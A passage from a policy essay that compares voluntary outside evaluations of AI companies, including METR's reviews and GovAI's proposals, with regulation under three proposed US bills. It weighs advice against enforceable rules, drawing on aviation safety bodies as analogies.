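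For AI labs, 90 days would often be longer than the gap between two models. It might be better to require a company to publish what it had done about each outstanding recommendation before it launches a new model. Lawmakers would also need to stop companies from answering "we are assessing this" indefinitely, as Meta can. After serious incidents, GovAI proposes a stronger requirement that developers write plans to fix the failures and that someone follow up to make sure they were fixed.

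Independent grading would be cheap to add. METR and OpenAI disagreed about only one recommendation, but from that disagreement readers could see exactly where OpenAI had published less than it implied. Graders need evidence, though, and a company's own answers may not provide it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, compares AI companies' safety practices partly by surveying them. Asked about incidents, OpenAI said it had developed response programmes and was improving them, which an outsider can neither confirm nor refute. The institute also found it unclear how an agreement among several labs to share threat information worked in practice.

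### Advice with a regulator behind it

Three bills in Congress would give outside evaluations the backing of a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to verify what companies do. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require a set level of human oversight.

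If a regulator could block releases, labs would treat advice differently. A company would have a reason to agree early to an evaluator's request for another month of tests, because the regulator could require them. The company might also become more guarded with the evaluator. The administration seems to have some of this leverage already, since Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise its current approach to releases. Without a statute, however, that leverage could end if the administration changed its mind or a new president took office.

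### Rules or advice

Critics of the voluntary approach argue that a company should not decide which limits apply to it. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for enforceable government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The history of train control supports their case where safeguards are expensive. A rule that binds every lab also removes most of the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

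Advice has some advantages over rules. Advisers can raise problems as soon as they notice them, including ones a legislature could hardly have anticipated, such as the badly defined answer options that METR found in Anthropic's staff survey. People may also speak more freely to a body that can't punish them. Since 1976 NASA has collected pilots' confidential reports of their own mistakes for the FAA, partly because pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator. GovAI wants to try a similar protection for AI companies that report incidents early.

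These advantages are reasons to keep an adviser separate from the regulator, as the NTSB is from the FAA, but they are weak reasons to do without a regulator. Companies would be somewhat less candid if they feared that any admission might lead to a new rule. Protection for early reports could limit that loss, but a purely advisory system cannot force a lab to pay for a safeguard it has rejected.

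Rules take time to come into force, however. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2026, a lab could release about nine models in that time. For those models, the auditors that the companies have promised to hire by 31 December may be the main outside check in the United States.
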